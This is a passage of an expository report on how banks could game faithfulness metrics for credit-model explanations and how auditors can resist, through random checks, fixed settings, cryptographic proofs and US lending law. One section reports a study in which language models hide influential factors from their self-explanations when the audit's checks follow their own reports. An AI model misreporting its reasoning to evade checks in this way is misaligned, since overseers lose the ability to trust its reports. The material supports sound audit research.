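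The definition is too narrow, though. Wickstrøm and colleagues point out that localisation metrics, which test whether an attribution falls inside a marked region of an image, usually have one setting or none. These metrics come close to meeting the definition, but they don't show what the model used. Hsia and colleagues also inflated comprehensiveness by changing the model, without changing any setting.

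A metric is tamper-resistant if someone with an interest in the result cannot raise the score without making the explanation more faithful. None of the metrics described so far fully meets this standard, so for now an auditor can only make tampering harder.

Gipiškis and Kurasova (2026), in *Evaluation Cards for XAI Metrics*, come close to the same idea. They propose a standard form for describing a metric, with a field called "gaming risk" for how an explanation method could score well without improving the property that the metric targets. In an audit, the risk comes from the bank as well as the explanation method, because the bank may control five parts of the test:

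| What the bank may control | How it could raise the score | What the audit needs | Partial remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Try many and report the best | Settings chosen without regard to the result | The auditor fixes them in advance and sees every result |
| Explanation | Generate many and submit the best | One explanation per decision, from a stated procedure | The auditor recomputes it |
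| Model | Treat the metric's altered inputs differently | The same behaviour in the test and in use | The auditor compares altered cases with realistic ones |
| Reference data | Pick reference values that hide a feature | Data that represent real applicants | The auditor draws the reference applicants |
| Cases examined | Submit decisions that are easy to explain | Cases that represent all decisions | The auditor draws the cases |

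### Fixing the settings in advance

Some psychologists preregister their studies, which means they publicly declare their hypotheses, experiments and analysis before they run anything. *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis* (2021) suggests that machine-learning researchers could also declare the range of settings they plan to search. A bank could likewise declare in advance the claim it wants to test, the metric, the replacement values, the step size and the number of cases.

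People interviewed for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) thought preregistration would discourage researchers from choosing a metric after seeing the results. But several said it couldn't guarantee valid results, and one said the best metric can be hard to know in advance. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) also notes that preregistration leaves plenty of room for p-hacking, or adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result.

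The bigger problem in an audit is that the bank already has the model, so it can try every setting in private and then register the one that gives the best result.

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) addresses a similar problem among researchers who use language models to label data. The researchers register their settings, then run them on the first eligible model released afterward, so they can't tune the settings on the model they will use. This works less well for a bank, because it builds its own next model and could train that model to suit the registered settings.

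The auditor could instead draw fresh cases after the bank registers its settings, which would remove any advantage due to luck. If twenty settings were equally favourable and their scores differed only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best would typically score about 0.09 above the average. Fresh cases would eliminate that difference. But some settings systematically favour one explanation method, as uniform noise favoured Saliency over LRP on handwritten digits, and that advantage would probably persist on fresh cases. The auditor therefore has to choose the settings herself, since registering the bank's choice only prevents later changes.

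### Reporting everything

If several settings are defensible, the bank should report results for all of them. An average such as Mean Resilience Rank makes it harder for the bank to choose the setting that favours it, as long as the bank doesn't write the list of settings.

Gipiškis and Kurasova propose a form that would help an auditor understand a metric. It covers the metric's assumptions, known failures and validation evidence, as well as which property takes priority if two metrics conflict, and why. In their example for the deletion area, they warn that an explanation could game the metric by highlighting pixels whose removal makes the image look so unnatural that the model's confidence collapses.

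The same example shows how easily documentation can go wrong, because it describes this trick as a way to get a "high" deletion score. But a collapse in confidence produces a low area under the deletion curve, which is the good result under the usual definition. The form has no field for whether a higher or lower score is better.

It also has no field for how many settings someone tried, because Gipiškis and Kurasova designed it for papers that introduce metrics. An auditor needs that number, and could probably get it most simply by running the metric on her own computers, where every attempt leaves a record. The bank could still practise privately on its own copy of the model, but it couldn't choose which official results to disclose.

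### Reference applicants, cases and explanations

The choice of reference applicant can improve a faithfulness score without looking suspicious. At the first bank, the reference has so far been an approved applicant with none of the three problems, who scores 0.1. An applicant whose only problem is a short job history also scores 0.1, so the bank could use that person as the reference instead.

"Removing" the short job history now means replacing it with another short job history, so it changes nothing. For the refused applicant with all three problems, the Shapley values for missed payments and high debt each rise from 0.30 to 0.40, and the value for job history falls from 0.20 to 0. The sufficiency loss of an explanation that names only the missed payments falls from 0.3 to 0. The bank has not changed the model, the explanation or the metric, and it has used a genuine approved applicant.

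An auditor can make this harder by drawing several approved applicants at random and averaging the results. She should also draw at random any data she uses to train an evaluator or a generative model. Both remedies depend on the bank giving her complete records.

Random selection matters even more for the cases. If 5% of the bank's explanations are badly wrong, fifty random cases have a 92% chance of including at least one, while fifty chosen by the bank may include none. The auditor should draw the cases after the bank has produced its explanations. The auditor could also compare the bank's list of decisions with refusal letters from applicants to check for omissions.

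If the auditor recomputes the explanations, the bank can't submit the best of many attempts. LIME and most SHAP software use random samples, so two honest runs can give slightly different attributions. The auditor should therefore also choose the random seed, the number that determines which samples the software draws. If her result matches the bank's, she knows the bank followed its stated procedure, but she still has to test whether that procedure produces faithful explanations.

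None of this stops the bank from connecting a different model, or one that recognises the metric's inputs. Carmichael and Scheirer's comparison of altered and realistic cases can expose some deceptive models, but the auditor needs to know where to set the threshold. Cryptographic proof can tie a result to a particular model, but that model could still recognise the metric's inputs.

### Does it help to keep the metric secret?

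If the bank doesn't know which metric the auditor will use, it can't easily optimise for it. Schools keep exam questions secret for the same reason.

*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) studies a related case, in which banks hide their lending rules from applicants. People try to learn such rules anyway. In Germany, for example, a campaign collected volunteers' data to reverse-engineer the secret formula of the credit-scoring company SCHUFA.

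An invented example illustrates their argument. Suppose a bank wants to lend to people who deserve a credit score of at least 50, and everybody can inflate their score by up to 10 points. If the bank sets the cutoff at 60 and applicants know this, everyone who deserves at least 50 can reach it, and nobody else can. If the cutoff is secret and applicants think it is 58, qualified people below 58 raise their scores to exactly 58 and those already above it do nothing. Because of this two-point mistake, the bank refuses everyone who started below 60, including all the qualified applicants who started between 50 and 60.

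Ghalme and colleagues call the resulting loss the price of opacity:

price of opacity = error rate when applicants have to guess the rule − error rate when they know it

Secrecy provably does more harm than good under certain conditions, and the harm was sometimes large in experiments, which included a dataset of loan requests. It was worse for people with few social connections, who had less information to learn from. But under other conditions, secrecy sometimes helps.

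The comparison with faithfulness metrics is loose, because it concerns applicants and lending rules. Still, an honest bank would face a similar problem with a secret metric. It couldn't check its explanations before the audit and might spend money improving the wrong thing. A dishonest bank could try to approximate the metric, as Hsia and colleagues did with EVAL-X.

A proof by Jethani and colleagues suggests why it is hard to prevent others from approximating the evaluator. They show that a perfectly trained EVAL-X evaluator gives each outcome its true probability given the visible features. Those probabilities depend only on the data, so making the evaluator more accurate doesn't make it harder to copy.

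It makes more sense for the auditor to publish the metric and keep the random draw secret. The bank can know which metric she will use and that she will test fifty cases, but not which fifty. A secret metric loses its value once somebody works it out, but the auditor can make a new draw for every audit.

### When silence avoids scrutiny

*How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives mathematically another reason that random draws matter. In its setup, a language model answers a question and then rates the influence of each factor in the question on its answer from 0 to 1. An auditor checks a factor by replacing it several times and rerunning the model each time. The factor's true influence is the share of all possible replacements that change the answer.

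Checking three replacements for every factor in 800 questions took about 14,000 runs per model. An auditor who can't do that many might sensibly make each factor's chance of being checked proportional to the influence stated in the model's explanation.

The model's penalty for a checked factor is the squared difference between its report and the measured influence. Measured influence varies by chance, so even a truthful report usually incurs a penalty. With n replacements, the average is:

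expected penalty if checked = (report − true influence)² + true influence × (1 − true influence) ÷ n

If a factor has a true influence of 0.5 and is tested with three replacements, its measured influence can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, but never exactly 0.5. A truthful report of 0.5 therefore receives an average penalty of 0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 3, or about 0.083. Reporting 0 instead adds 0.25, for a total of about 0.333.

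If the auditor checks the factor, truth is clearly better. But she never checks a factor with a reported influence of 0, so hiding it costs nothing. The table shows the expected penalty for a question with four such factors, when the auditor can check only one:

| Report | Checks follow the report | Checks are random |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for every factor (truthful) | 0.083 | **0.083** |
| 0 for every factor | **0** | 0.333 |

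The zero in the second row depends on Zhang and colleagues' stated assumption that a report with no important factors triggers no checks. A real auditor would find such a report suspicious, but the model could add one irrelevant factor, such as the applicant's middle initial, and report its influence as 0.01. Every check would then test the middle initial and find no influence, for a penalty of 0.01², or 0.0001.

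Giving the model a bonus for each reported factor that the auditor checks creates the opposite problem. When the auditor checks an irrelevant factor, the model receives the bonus minus the square of the value it reported. If the bonus is 0.25, the model gains from any false report below 0.5.

### Checks that don't depend on the report

Random checks remove the advantage of silence. If the auditor checks a factor with a fixed probability σ, the expected penalty is:

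σ × [ (report − true influence)² + noise ]

The model's report affects only the squared difference, not σ or the noise. That difference is smallest when the report equals the true influence, so the best report for every factor is its true influence, as long as each factor has some chance of being checked. The auditor can announce this rule publicly without weakening it.

Zhang and colleagues also considered a compromise that reserves part of the budget for random checks and spends the rest according to the report. They tested the rules on a simulated agent that always chose the report with the lowest expected penalty. The agent used the measured influences from 4,000 pairs of a language model and a question.

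When checks followed the report and there was no bonus, the agent probably hid practically every factor that mattered. It suppressed 36.9% of factors and reported the other 63.1% truthfully. With a bonus, it inflated irrelevant factors, and these made up exactly 63.1% of the total. The factors it reported truthfully without a bonus were therefore probably the irrelevant ones, which a truthful report leaves out.

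With fully random checks, all its reports were truthful. Reserving a tenth of the checking budget for random checks produced about 98% truthful reporting. Zhang and colleagues got the same 98% with two other scoring formulas, so the benefit doesn't depend on squared differences.

### How much of the budget should be random?

Making a tenth of the checks random isn't always enough. In the four-factor example, the penalty for telling the truth is 0.083 however the auditor divides her budget. If a share α of the checks is random, the penalty for silence is α × 0.333. Telling the truth therefore carries the lower penalty only if α is above 0.083 ÷ 0.333, or 25%.

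The required share is larger when many factors are irrelevant, because random checks often land on those. If q is the share of factors that matter and they all have the same influence, the general result from Zhang and colleagues becomes:

α must exceed 1 ÷ (1 + q × influence² ÷ noise)

With three replacements per check, this gives:

| Share of factors that matter | Random share needed if influence is 0.5 | Random share needed if influence is 0.9 |
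|---|---|---|
| All | 25% | 4% |
| 40% | 45% | 8% |
| 10% | 77% | 27% |

A tenth was probably enough in the simulation because there was little noise. On one of the four datasets, each replacement deleted a fact and the models ran without random sampling, so all three trials should have given the same answer. When a factor always changes the answer, there is no noise, and any random share above zero makes telling the truth better than staying silent. More replacements also lower the required share. If all factors matter and have an influence of 0.5, twelve replacements per check would reduce it from 25% to about 8%.

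The auditor should write the list of factors herself. A bank that writes it could add irrelevant factors to make random checks less effective, or group factors to improve its score. When Zhang and colleagues merged five factors into two groups on BBQ, a set of questions about social bias, the average score rose from 0.709 to 0.794 out of 1, even though the models' answers and original reports were the same.

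The theorem about mixed checks compares a truthful report only with one that hides everything. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that it leaves out partly false reports. In their simulations, truthful reports did better than every partly false report they tried when at least a tenth of the checks were random. A small example shows that this doesn't hold in general.

Suppose missed payments have an influence of 0.5 and the applicant's first name has none. The auditor makes one check, with a 50% chance that she picks the factor at random and a 50% chance that she follows the report:

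| Reported influence of payments and name | Chance of checking payments | Chance of checking name | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0 (truthful) | 75% | 25% | 0.0625 |
| 0 and 0 | 25% | 25% | 0.0833 |
| 0.5 and 0.1 | 67% | 33% | **0.0589** |

A truthful report scores better than silence, as the theorem implies, but a small false claim about the name scores better than either. It draws some checks away from the noisy factor with very little penalty. The false claim doesn't hide the missed payments, but it means that a truthful report is guaranteed to score best only when all the checks are random. An auditor who expects noisy results should probably use only random checks, unless she has a strong reason to focus on particular factors.

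### Would real models and banks respond this way?

Zhang and colleagues also gave five Qwen and DeepSeek models a menu of possible reports and told them how the auditor would choose her checks. When the menu listed the expected reward for each report, the models nearly always suppressed factors under report-based checks and told the truth under random ones. When the models had to calculate the rewards themselves, they chose the truthful report much less often.

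The result with listed rewards is weak evidence of strategic behaviour, because the prompt told the models to pick the option with the highest reward shown. A model could do that without understanding the audit. In a longer experiment, where models received feedback on their scores over several rounds, report-based checks led to more suppression. The two strongest models showed the difference early in a 20-round game. Zhang and colleagues treat this as evidence only of the effect's direction. A bank's staff, however, could work out the rewards themselves.

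Models can also leave out important factors without any incentive to do so. In one BBQ question, Helen did badly on the maths part of an interview and John did well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro answered that John was good at maths and gave gender an influence of 0, but its answer changed when the test altered the people's identities. Checks based on the model's report would never have covered gender, while random checks could have.

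The example may not show bias, though. If the test swapped the two names, the new text said that Helen had done well, so even an unbiased model should have changed its answer. Zhang and colleagues found that estimates for individual factors varied noticeably with the type of replacement, but average scores hardly changed. An auditor who wants to accuse a bank of hiding a particular factor therefore needs to examine the replacements.

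The theory also assumes that whoever writes the report cares only about the score. A bank that illegally considers nationality might accept a lower score to hide it. With ten factors and one random check per application, hiding a factor that always decides the outcome adds only 0.1 to the expected penalty. Random checks are more useful here for catching the bank. Over thirty applications, the auditor has a 96% chance of checking nationality at least once, and can then impose a much more serious consequence than a lower score.

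Finally, the rule encourages reports that are truthful by the test's own definition of influence, which replaces one factor at a time. If the first bank refuses everyone above 0.5, the applicant with all three problems is still refused after any single replacement. All three factors therefore have a true influence of 0, and the report with the best possible score would be one in which none of them mattered. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such tests miss interactions between factors.

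## What can be verified without seeing the model?

Random checks work only if the auditor can change an application and run the model again. A refused applicant, or a consumer group that collects refusal letters, has only the decisions and the explanations. Other auditors can query the model freely, and a few can inspect its weights and training data. The bank can also use cryptography to prove certain facts about its model while keeping the model secret.

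### Decisions and explanations only

In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much an outsider can verify. Their auditor receives data on a random sample of people, along with the decision and explanation each person got. She can't choose the cases or query the model on altered versions of them.

A local explanation can be treated as a simple rule plus the region in which the rule is supposed to hold. For example, in "we refuse applicants who owe more than £20,000 and have spent less than two years in their job", the rule is "refuse" and the region is everyone who fits that description. The Anchors method produces explanations like this. LIME and gradient saliency give a linear formula as the rule and don't state the region, which is in effect a small area around the applicant.

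The auditor wants to know how often the rule and the model disagree:

local loss = share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model give different decisions

explainability loss = share of people whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ

γ is the error she will tolerate, such as 10%. To estimate the local loss of one explanation, she needs other people from her sample who fall inside its region. The difficulty therefore depends on how much of the population each region contains. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the smallest such share the locality, λ, and prove that the number of cases the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ. With too few cases, every auditing procedure has some model and set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time.

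A rough calculation shows how quickly the regions empty. Suppose an explanation covers everyone who resembles the applicant on every feature, and that a third of all applicants count as similar on any one feature. If the features are unrelated, the region contains (1/3)^d of the applicants, where d is the number of features:

| Features | Share of applicants in the region | Cases needed to expect ten in the region |
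|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 in 27 | 270 |
| 12 | 1 in 531,441 | 5.3 million |
| 20 | 1 in 3.5 billion | 35 billion |

The German credit dataset has twenty features. Because real features are related to each other, a region would hold more people than it would if the features were independent. But a photograph has thousands of pixels, so its regions could still be nearly empty. If nobody else in the sample falls inside a region, the bank could have made the explanation up and no decision in the sample would contradict it.

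Larger regions would be easier to check, but the rule may then be wrong. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example with data on three concentric spheres, where the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear rule with a ball-shaped region either has a local loss of at least 1/6 or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data, where d is the number of dimensions. With twenty dimensions, that is about one point in 1.2 billion. Although the model is simple, its boundary is curved, so a linear rule can match it only in a tiny patch.

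They also prove that auditing is possible when the regions are large. The auditor then needs roughly 1/(λγ²ε²) cases, where ε is the relative precision she wants. If every region contains at least 1% of applicants and she wants to tell a 9% error rate from an 11% one, she needs about a million cases, ignoring constants and logarithms. A regulator might get that many from a large bank, but a consumer group probably wouldn't.

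The result doesn't cover SHAP, whose attributions don't come with a region or a rule. It is also a worst-case result, so discovery can't be guaranteed but could still happen by luck. Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, reviewed a paper by Babic and Cohen and noted that people who compare their explanations may find that the decision-maker gave them different rules. This could embarrass a bank, but it wouldn't prove dishonesty, because a complicated model can have different, equally accurate local explanations for two applicants.

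### Choosing the questions

An auditor who can query the model doesn't have to wait for a suitable applicant. In *XAudit*, Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022) asked whether explanations help such an auditor. Their auditor wants to know whether a model is sensitive to a feature such as sex, meaning that two people who differ only in that feature can get different decisions. She knows the type of model and receives a decision and an explanation for each query.

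An auditor could ignore the explanations and test random pairs of people who differ only in sex. If 1% of such pairs get different decisions, testing 299 pairs gives her a 95% chance of finding at least one that does. This works for any type of model. Explanations are therefore worth having only if they reduce the number of queries she needs.

For a linear model, which adds up weighted features and compares the total with a cut-off, one counterfactual is enough to work out the features' relative weights. The boundary between approval and refusal is flat, so the shortest route across it is perpendicular to it, and each feature changes along that route in proportion to its weight. If the closest approved applicant differs from the refused one by three units of debt and one unit of income, and is the same age, then the weight on debt is three times as large as the weight on income, and the weight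 on age is zero.

The shortcut fails for our first bank. Suppose it refuses everyone who scores above 0.7. The closest approved version of the applicant with all three problems has a longer job history but the same missed payments and high debt, and scores 0.6. An auditor who treated the model as linear would wrongly conclude that missed payments don't matter. The bank refuses someone with missed payments and a short job history, who scores 0.9, but would approve the same person without the missed payments.

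Other kinds of explanation help less reliably. In the worst case, Anchors explanations of a linear model help the auditor no more than the decisions alone. Suppose she is looking for the bank's debt limit and learns that it refuses someone who owes £30,000. A true explanation that the bank also refuses everyone who owes more doesn't bring her any closer to the limit. Typical anchors were more useful in experiments, and on income data they more than halved the number of queries needed for a given accuracy.

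For decision trees, the explanation is the path of questions that led to the decision. The auditor might have to explore the whole tree, but on average she needed far fewer queries:

| Dataset | Nodes in the tree | Average queries with explanations | Average queries with random testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 188 | 11 | 248 |
| Forest type | 4,196 | 2 | 9 |
| Credit default | 1,030 | 54 | 905 |

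All of these savings depend on the bank answering truthfully. If it answers every query using the same substitute model, the auditor can't detect this from the answers. Yadav and colleagues suggest that the bank could give its model to a trusted third party, who would answer the queries instead.

If the decisions are genuine and only the explanations are false, the auditor can check the explanations, but this may take more work than the explanations save. Checking an anchor's stated accuracy to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 sampled cases by the formula in *XAudit*, while random testing needed only 299 pairs to find a sensitivity that affects 1% of pairs. Yadav and colleagues therefore recommend testing without explanations when the risk of lying is high.

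### When the bank and the applicant have opposed interests

Bordt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. An explanation must be true to help an applicant contest a decision or do better next time, but a bank with many plausible explanations can pick the one hardest to contest.

The provider controls the explanation method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. The choice of model is the hardest to challenge. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest (a collection of decision trees) agreed on 94% of predictions, but their SHAP explanations could differ even when they made the same prediction for a patient. On German credit data, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for one model also worked for another. A bank could therefore pick the model with the more convenient explanations and truthfully say that it was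 as accurate as the alternative.

SHAP's output can also look informative when the training labels have no real relationship to the features. On a breast cancer dataset, Bordt and colleagues found it hard to distinguish the explanations of a classifier with 96% accuracy from those of the same type of classifier trained on random labels.

Bordt and colleagues advise examiners to test the decisions directly, because even checking that an explanation is related to the model at all requires querying the model. If society is unwilling to give the provider any discretion, they see no solution except to ban black-box models for that purpose and require simpler ones that people can read. But they know of no research on how well those simpler models work when the parties have opposing interests.

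Cardiff University's *AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* argues in reply that an explanation can be genuine even though it simplifies. A driver who forgot to press the clutch can truthfully give that as the reason the engine died, without describing the chemistry of combustion. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects explanations merely because they leave things out, but it doesn't answer the objection about incentives, because the bank also chooses which details to leave out.

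*XAudit* is a more direct challenge, since it shows that explanations can save an examiner many queries even when she could test the model without them. But this result applies to truthful providers, whereas Bordt and colleagues are concerned with providers who have a reason to mislead. Carmichael and Scheirer do assume a deceptive auditee, and their defence needs only query access. It can repair an explanation when a model treats altered inputs differently, but it doesn't help the auditor choose between several honest explanations.

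The criticism is therefore strongest when the bank makes all four choices. If the auditor fixes the explanation method, the settings and the reference data, the bank can still choose the model but can no longer pick a convenient explanation after the decision.

### Looking inside

An auditor who has the source code, weights and training data can also check that the explanation software follows its published method and look for code that treats test inputs differently. Bordt and colleagues note that she can also retrain the model with other settings and produce alternative explanations. Several of the stronger faithfulness tests, including ROAR, F-Fidelity and attention masking, need this access.

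Full access to the model doesn't settle every dispute. If the bank's network is accurate and its design is reasonable, the auditor has no obvious grounds for demanding a different network with different explanations. A deceptive component may also be hard to find if it consists of learned weights rather than readable code.

Developers of the most capable AI models already give some outsiders more than query access. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought. An auditor of self-explanations would also want this raw reasoning, because a company could edit or summarise it before showing it.

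Access to documents can matter too. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* draws on a version of a company risk report that includes five passages omitted from the public one. The reviewers also saw a draft of an internal review and received answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) published both the original and the updated review, each with an appendix on how the two differ. These reviews concern the dangers of advanced AI, not the faithfulness of explanations, but a bank could give its auditor similar access under a confidentiality agreement.

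### Proof in place of access

A bank may refuse to show anyone its model because the model is valuable or contains private information. An auditor can still use two cryptographic tools to answer some of her questions without access to the model.

To make a commitment, the bank runs its model's weights through a mathematical procedure that produces a short fingerprint, then publishes the fingerprint. Nobody can work out the weights from the fingerprint, and the bank can't later find different weights that match it. If the bank switches models, it can no longer produce valid proofs for the published fingerprint.

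A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing the data. For example, the bank could keep the weights hidden and still prove that the committed model gives an applicant a refusal score of 0.9. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes how this works. Software rewrites the calculation as a long list of equations, and the bank commits to all the intermediate values. The verifier then sends random challenges that the bank can answer consistently only if the equations hold. One common technique checks a sum of about a million terms in 20 short rounds, and a false sum has a negligible chance of passing.

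An auditor can check a proof quickly, but producing one takes a lot of computation. Xia and colleagues cite a system that takes 803 seconds to prove one pass of a 13-billion-parameter language model over 2,048 tokens. Proving one step of fine-tuning takes about a thousand times as long as the step itself. Other methods need less computation but require different kinds of trust. Special hardware can certify which program it ran if the auditor trusts the manufacturer. Several providers can also run the same calculation and compare results, which works if at least one of them is honest.

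### Proving a LIME explanation

*ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer and colleagues, 2025) applies these tools to explanations in response to Bordt and colleagues. The system is meant to stop a bank from using one model for decisions and another for explanations, or from changing the explanation method for an inconvenient applicant.

The bank first commits to its model's weights and to a secret random number. It also either commits to the settings of LIME or publishes them. The structure of the network is public. An applicant then submits her details and a random number of her own, and receives a decision, an explanation and a proof.

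The proof covers each part of LIME's calculation:

- The altered copies come from a fixed formula that combines both random numbers, so the bank can't pick copies that suit it.
- The outputs for those copies come from the committed model.
- Each copy has the correct weight for its distance from the applicant.
- The coefficients in the explanation are very close to the best fit.

For the last part, the bank solves the fitting problem outside the proof, because solving it inside would be slow, and then proves that no other solution could be much better.

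Yadav and colleagues tested the system on two credit datasets and one income dataset, with 300 altered copies per explanation. For the neural networks, proving a standard LIME explanation took at most about 1.5 minutes on a server with 64 processors. The proof was at most 13 kilobytes, and the applicant could check it in about 0.12 seconds. This is a big improvement on the outsider's position at the start of this section, because an applicant can verify her own explanation without collecting anyone else's.

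The networks were tiny, though, with two layers of 16 units and fewer than 1,000 weights. A LIME explanation requires a separate run of the model for every altered copy of the input. At 803 seconds per run, 300 runs of the 13-billion-parameter model would take about 67 hours to prove. Xia and colleagues also list the company Attestable, which reports proving 53 tokens per second for a 31-billion-parameter model. At that rate, 300 inputs of the same length would take a little over three hours. Both estimates assume that proving time grows in proportion to the number of runs, and they leave out the proof of the linear fit.

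### A correct calculation can still be unfaithful

The proof shows that the bank ran LIME as specified on the committed model, but not that the result describes the model well. *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) makes the same point about language models, which can correctly compute a confident falsehood and still pass verification.

In *ExpProof*, a valid proof can accompany an empty explanation. If an applicant is far from the boundary between approval and refusal, the model may refuse every altered copy that LIME generates, which leaves the fitted formula with no differences to explain. Yadav and colleagues therefore also tried BorderLIME, which first searches for a nearby point with the opposite decision and explains the model there. This raised the average proving time from 1.17 to 4.85 minutes. The explanations were at least as faithful as standard LIME's and sometimes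 more so.

They measured faithfulness separately, as the share of 1,000 nearby points on which the explanation's formula and the model gave the same decision. A bank could in principle prove this score too, because it is also a calculation. The auditor would then know that the score was correct for the committed model. But the choice of metric and settings would matter as much as before, as would the possibility that the model recognises altered inputs.

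Yadav and colleagues acknowledge that a bank could train a model to make biased decisions and still produce innocent-looking explanations, which *ExpProof* would verify. They suggest that the bank could also prove that it followed an approved training procedure. But the bank would still choose the training data.

### What certification leaves out

*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) shows that control over the training data is a serious weakness in certificates for properties such as accuracy and fairness. With these certificates, a company proves that a secret model passes a test on a particular dataset. The certificate is useful only if the model behaves the same way on new cases, which the cryptography doesn't guarantee.

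The guarantee fails when the company knows the test cases before it commits to a model. It can then choose training data that leads to good behaviour on those cases and bad behaviour elsewhere, even if the training follows the approved procedure, the commitment is genuine and every proof is valid. In one demonstration, a model had over 99% accuracy on the audit data and less than 30% on fresh data from the same population. In another, a model looked almost perfectly fair in the audit and was almost as unfair as possible afterwards. Standard statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data didn't reliably reveal the problem.

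Luck and colleagues examined nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable. Three lack the necessary protection. The other three don't specify when the company sees the test data but suggest using public datasets, which the company could obtain in advance. Luck and colleagues emphasise that the cryptography in these schemes is sound and that the problem is the gap between what it proves and what an auditor wants to know.

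In their remedy, the company first commits to its model, then the auditor draws fresh cases at random, and then the company proves how the model performs on them. Because the company commits before the auditor draws the cases, it can't adapt the model to them.

They also calculate how many cases the auditor needs. Suppose she wants to certify an error rate of at most t and allows a margin of δ, so a model passes if its measured error on n cases is no more than t + δ. The chance of failing a model whose true error is within t, or of passing one whose true error is above t + 2δ, is at most:

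2e^(−2nδ²)

With 10,000 cases and a margin of two percentage points, this is below 0.1%. If t is 5%, a model that passes almost certainly has a true error of at most 9%. The same formula would work for the share of explanations that fail a faithfulness test. With only 50 cases, the margin would have to be about 28 points for the same confidence, so a small sample can reveal bad explanations but can't show that they are rare.

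The auditor can't reuse cases once the company has seen them, so she has to keep collecting new ones, hide them with further cryptography, or monitor the model continuously while it is in use. The remedy also doesn't yet work for certificates of differential privacy, which limits how much a model can reveal about any one person in its training data. Those certificates depend on assumptions about the training data that nobody has checked. Formal proofs show that the attacks succeed against decision trees, but the evidence for neural networks is preliminary.

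Testing on fresh cases also doesn't protect a faithfulness score from a wrapper like the one Hsia and colleagues built, because the wrapper would detect incomplete versions of new applications as easily as those of old ones. A bank that committed to such a model could correctly prove that its inflated score holds for applicants in general.

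## Can these metrics show that an explanation meets the law?

A US bank that refuses someone credit must be ready to tell the applicant why. This duty dates from 1976, when Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), and it applies whether the bank uses a machine-learning model or a simple scorecard. A high faithfulness score may not show that the bank's stated reasons are accurate, because the law allows more than one method of choosing reasons, and two allowed methods can produce different reasons for the same applicant.

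### What a refusal letter has to contain

Once an application is complete, the bank has 30 days to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must either state its reasons or tell her she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the Act, rules out uninformative reasons such as "you did not reach our qualifying score".

The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sets out the details in *Comment for 1002.9*, its official interpretation of Regulation B. The reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The bank must disclose every principal reason, even one with no obvious link to creditworthiness, such as the age of the applicant's car. The CFPB sets no fixed number of reasons but thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The bank doesn't have to explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence"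 is enough.

Shanklin and colleagues read the accuracy requirement as legally requiring explanations to be faithful. This seems right, but the requirement covers the whole decision, and a faithfulness metric tests only the explanation of the model. If the bank automatically refuses anyone who has been bankrupt, the letter must name the bankruptcy. If an applicant passes the model and a loan officer then refuses her, the reasons must come from the officer's review. In both cases, a perfect score for the model's explanation would not show that the letter gave the right reasons.

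The duty also concerns what the bank scored, which may differ from what predicts default. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, measure how much a factor adds to what the rest of the credit record already shows. Suppose applicants with a similar record have a 10% chance of default, and including this applicant's credit-card use raises the estimate to 20%. Her card use then multiplies the estimated odds of default by 2.25. But card use can account for much of a model's score even when it adds little information beyond her payment history. Sudjianto and Burakov stress that their measure is not a reason for refusal, because a reason has to explain the score that the bank's model produced.

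### Withdrawn guidance and a surviving duty

In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the CFPB told lenders not to use a model so complex that they couldn't give specific and accurate reasons. It added in a note that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. This came close to requiring a faithfulness test, but the CFPB named no metric or pass mark. In *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023), it warned lenders not to rely on the checklist in its sample forms if the listed reasons were inaccurate.

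The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. Its Federal Register notice (2025) gave three grounds: guidance should reduce the burden on companies, the CFPB was cutting back its enforcement, and nobody had a strong enough interest in relying on the documents. The CFPB described the withdrawal as "not necessarily final". The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) points out that the CFPB did not criticise any particular document and that the Act, Regulation B and the official interpretation did not change.

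In April 2026 the CFPB changed Regulation B. According to the CFPB's summary, *12 CFR Part 1002*, the rule removed the "effects test", under which a lending policy could be unlawful because of its unequal results even if nobody intended to discriminate. It also narrowed the ban on discouraging applicants and restricted credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. The rule took effect on 21 July 2026, according to the law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Shanklin and colleagues note that the rule kept the duty to give reasons and the ban on intentional discrimination.

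The 2022 circular is therefore useful as a record of how the regulator once read the law, but a bank or auditor should rely on the official interpretation.

### How the Wells Fargo procedure picks reasons

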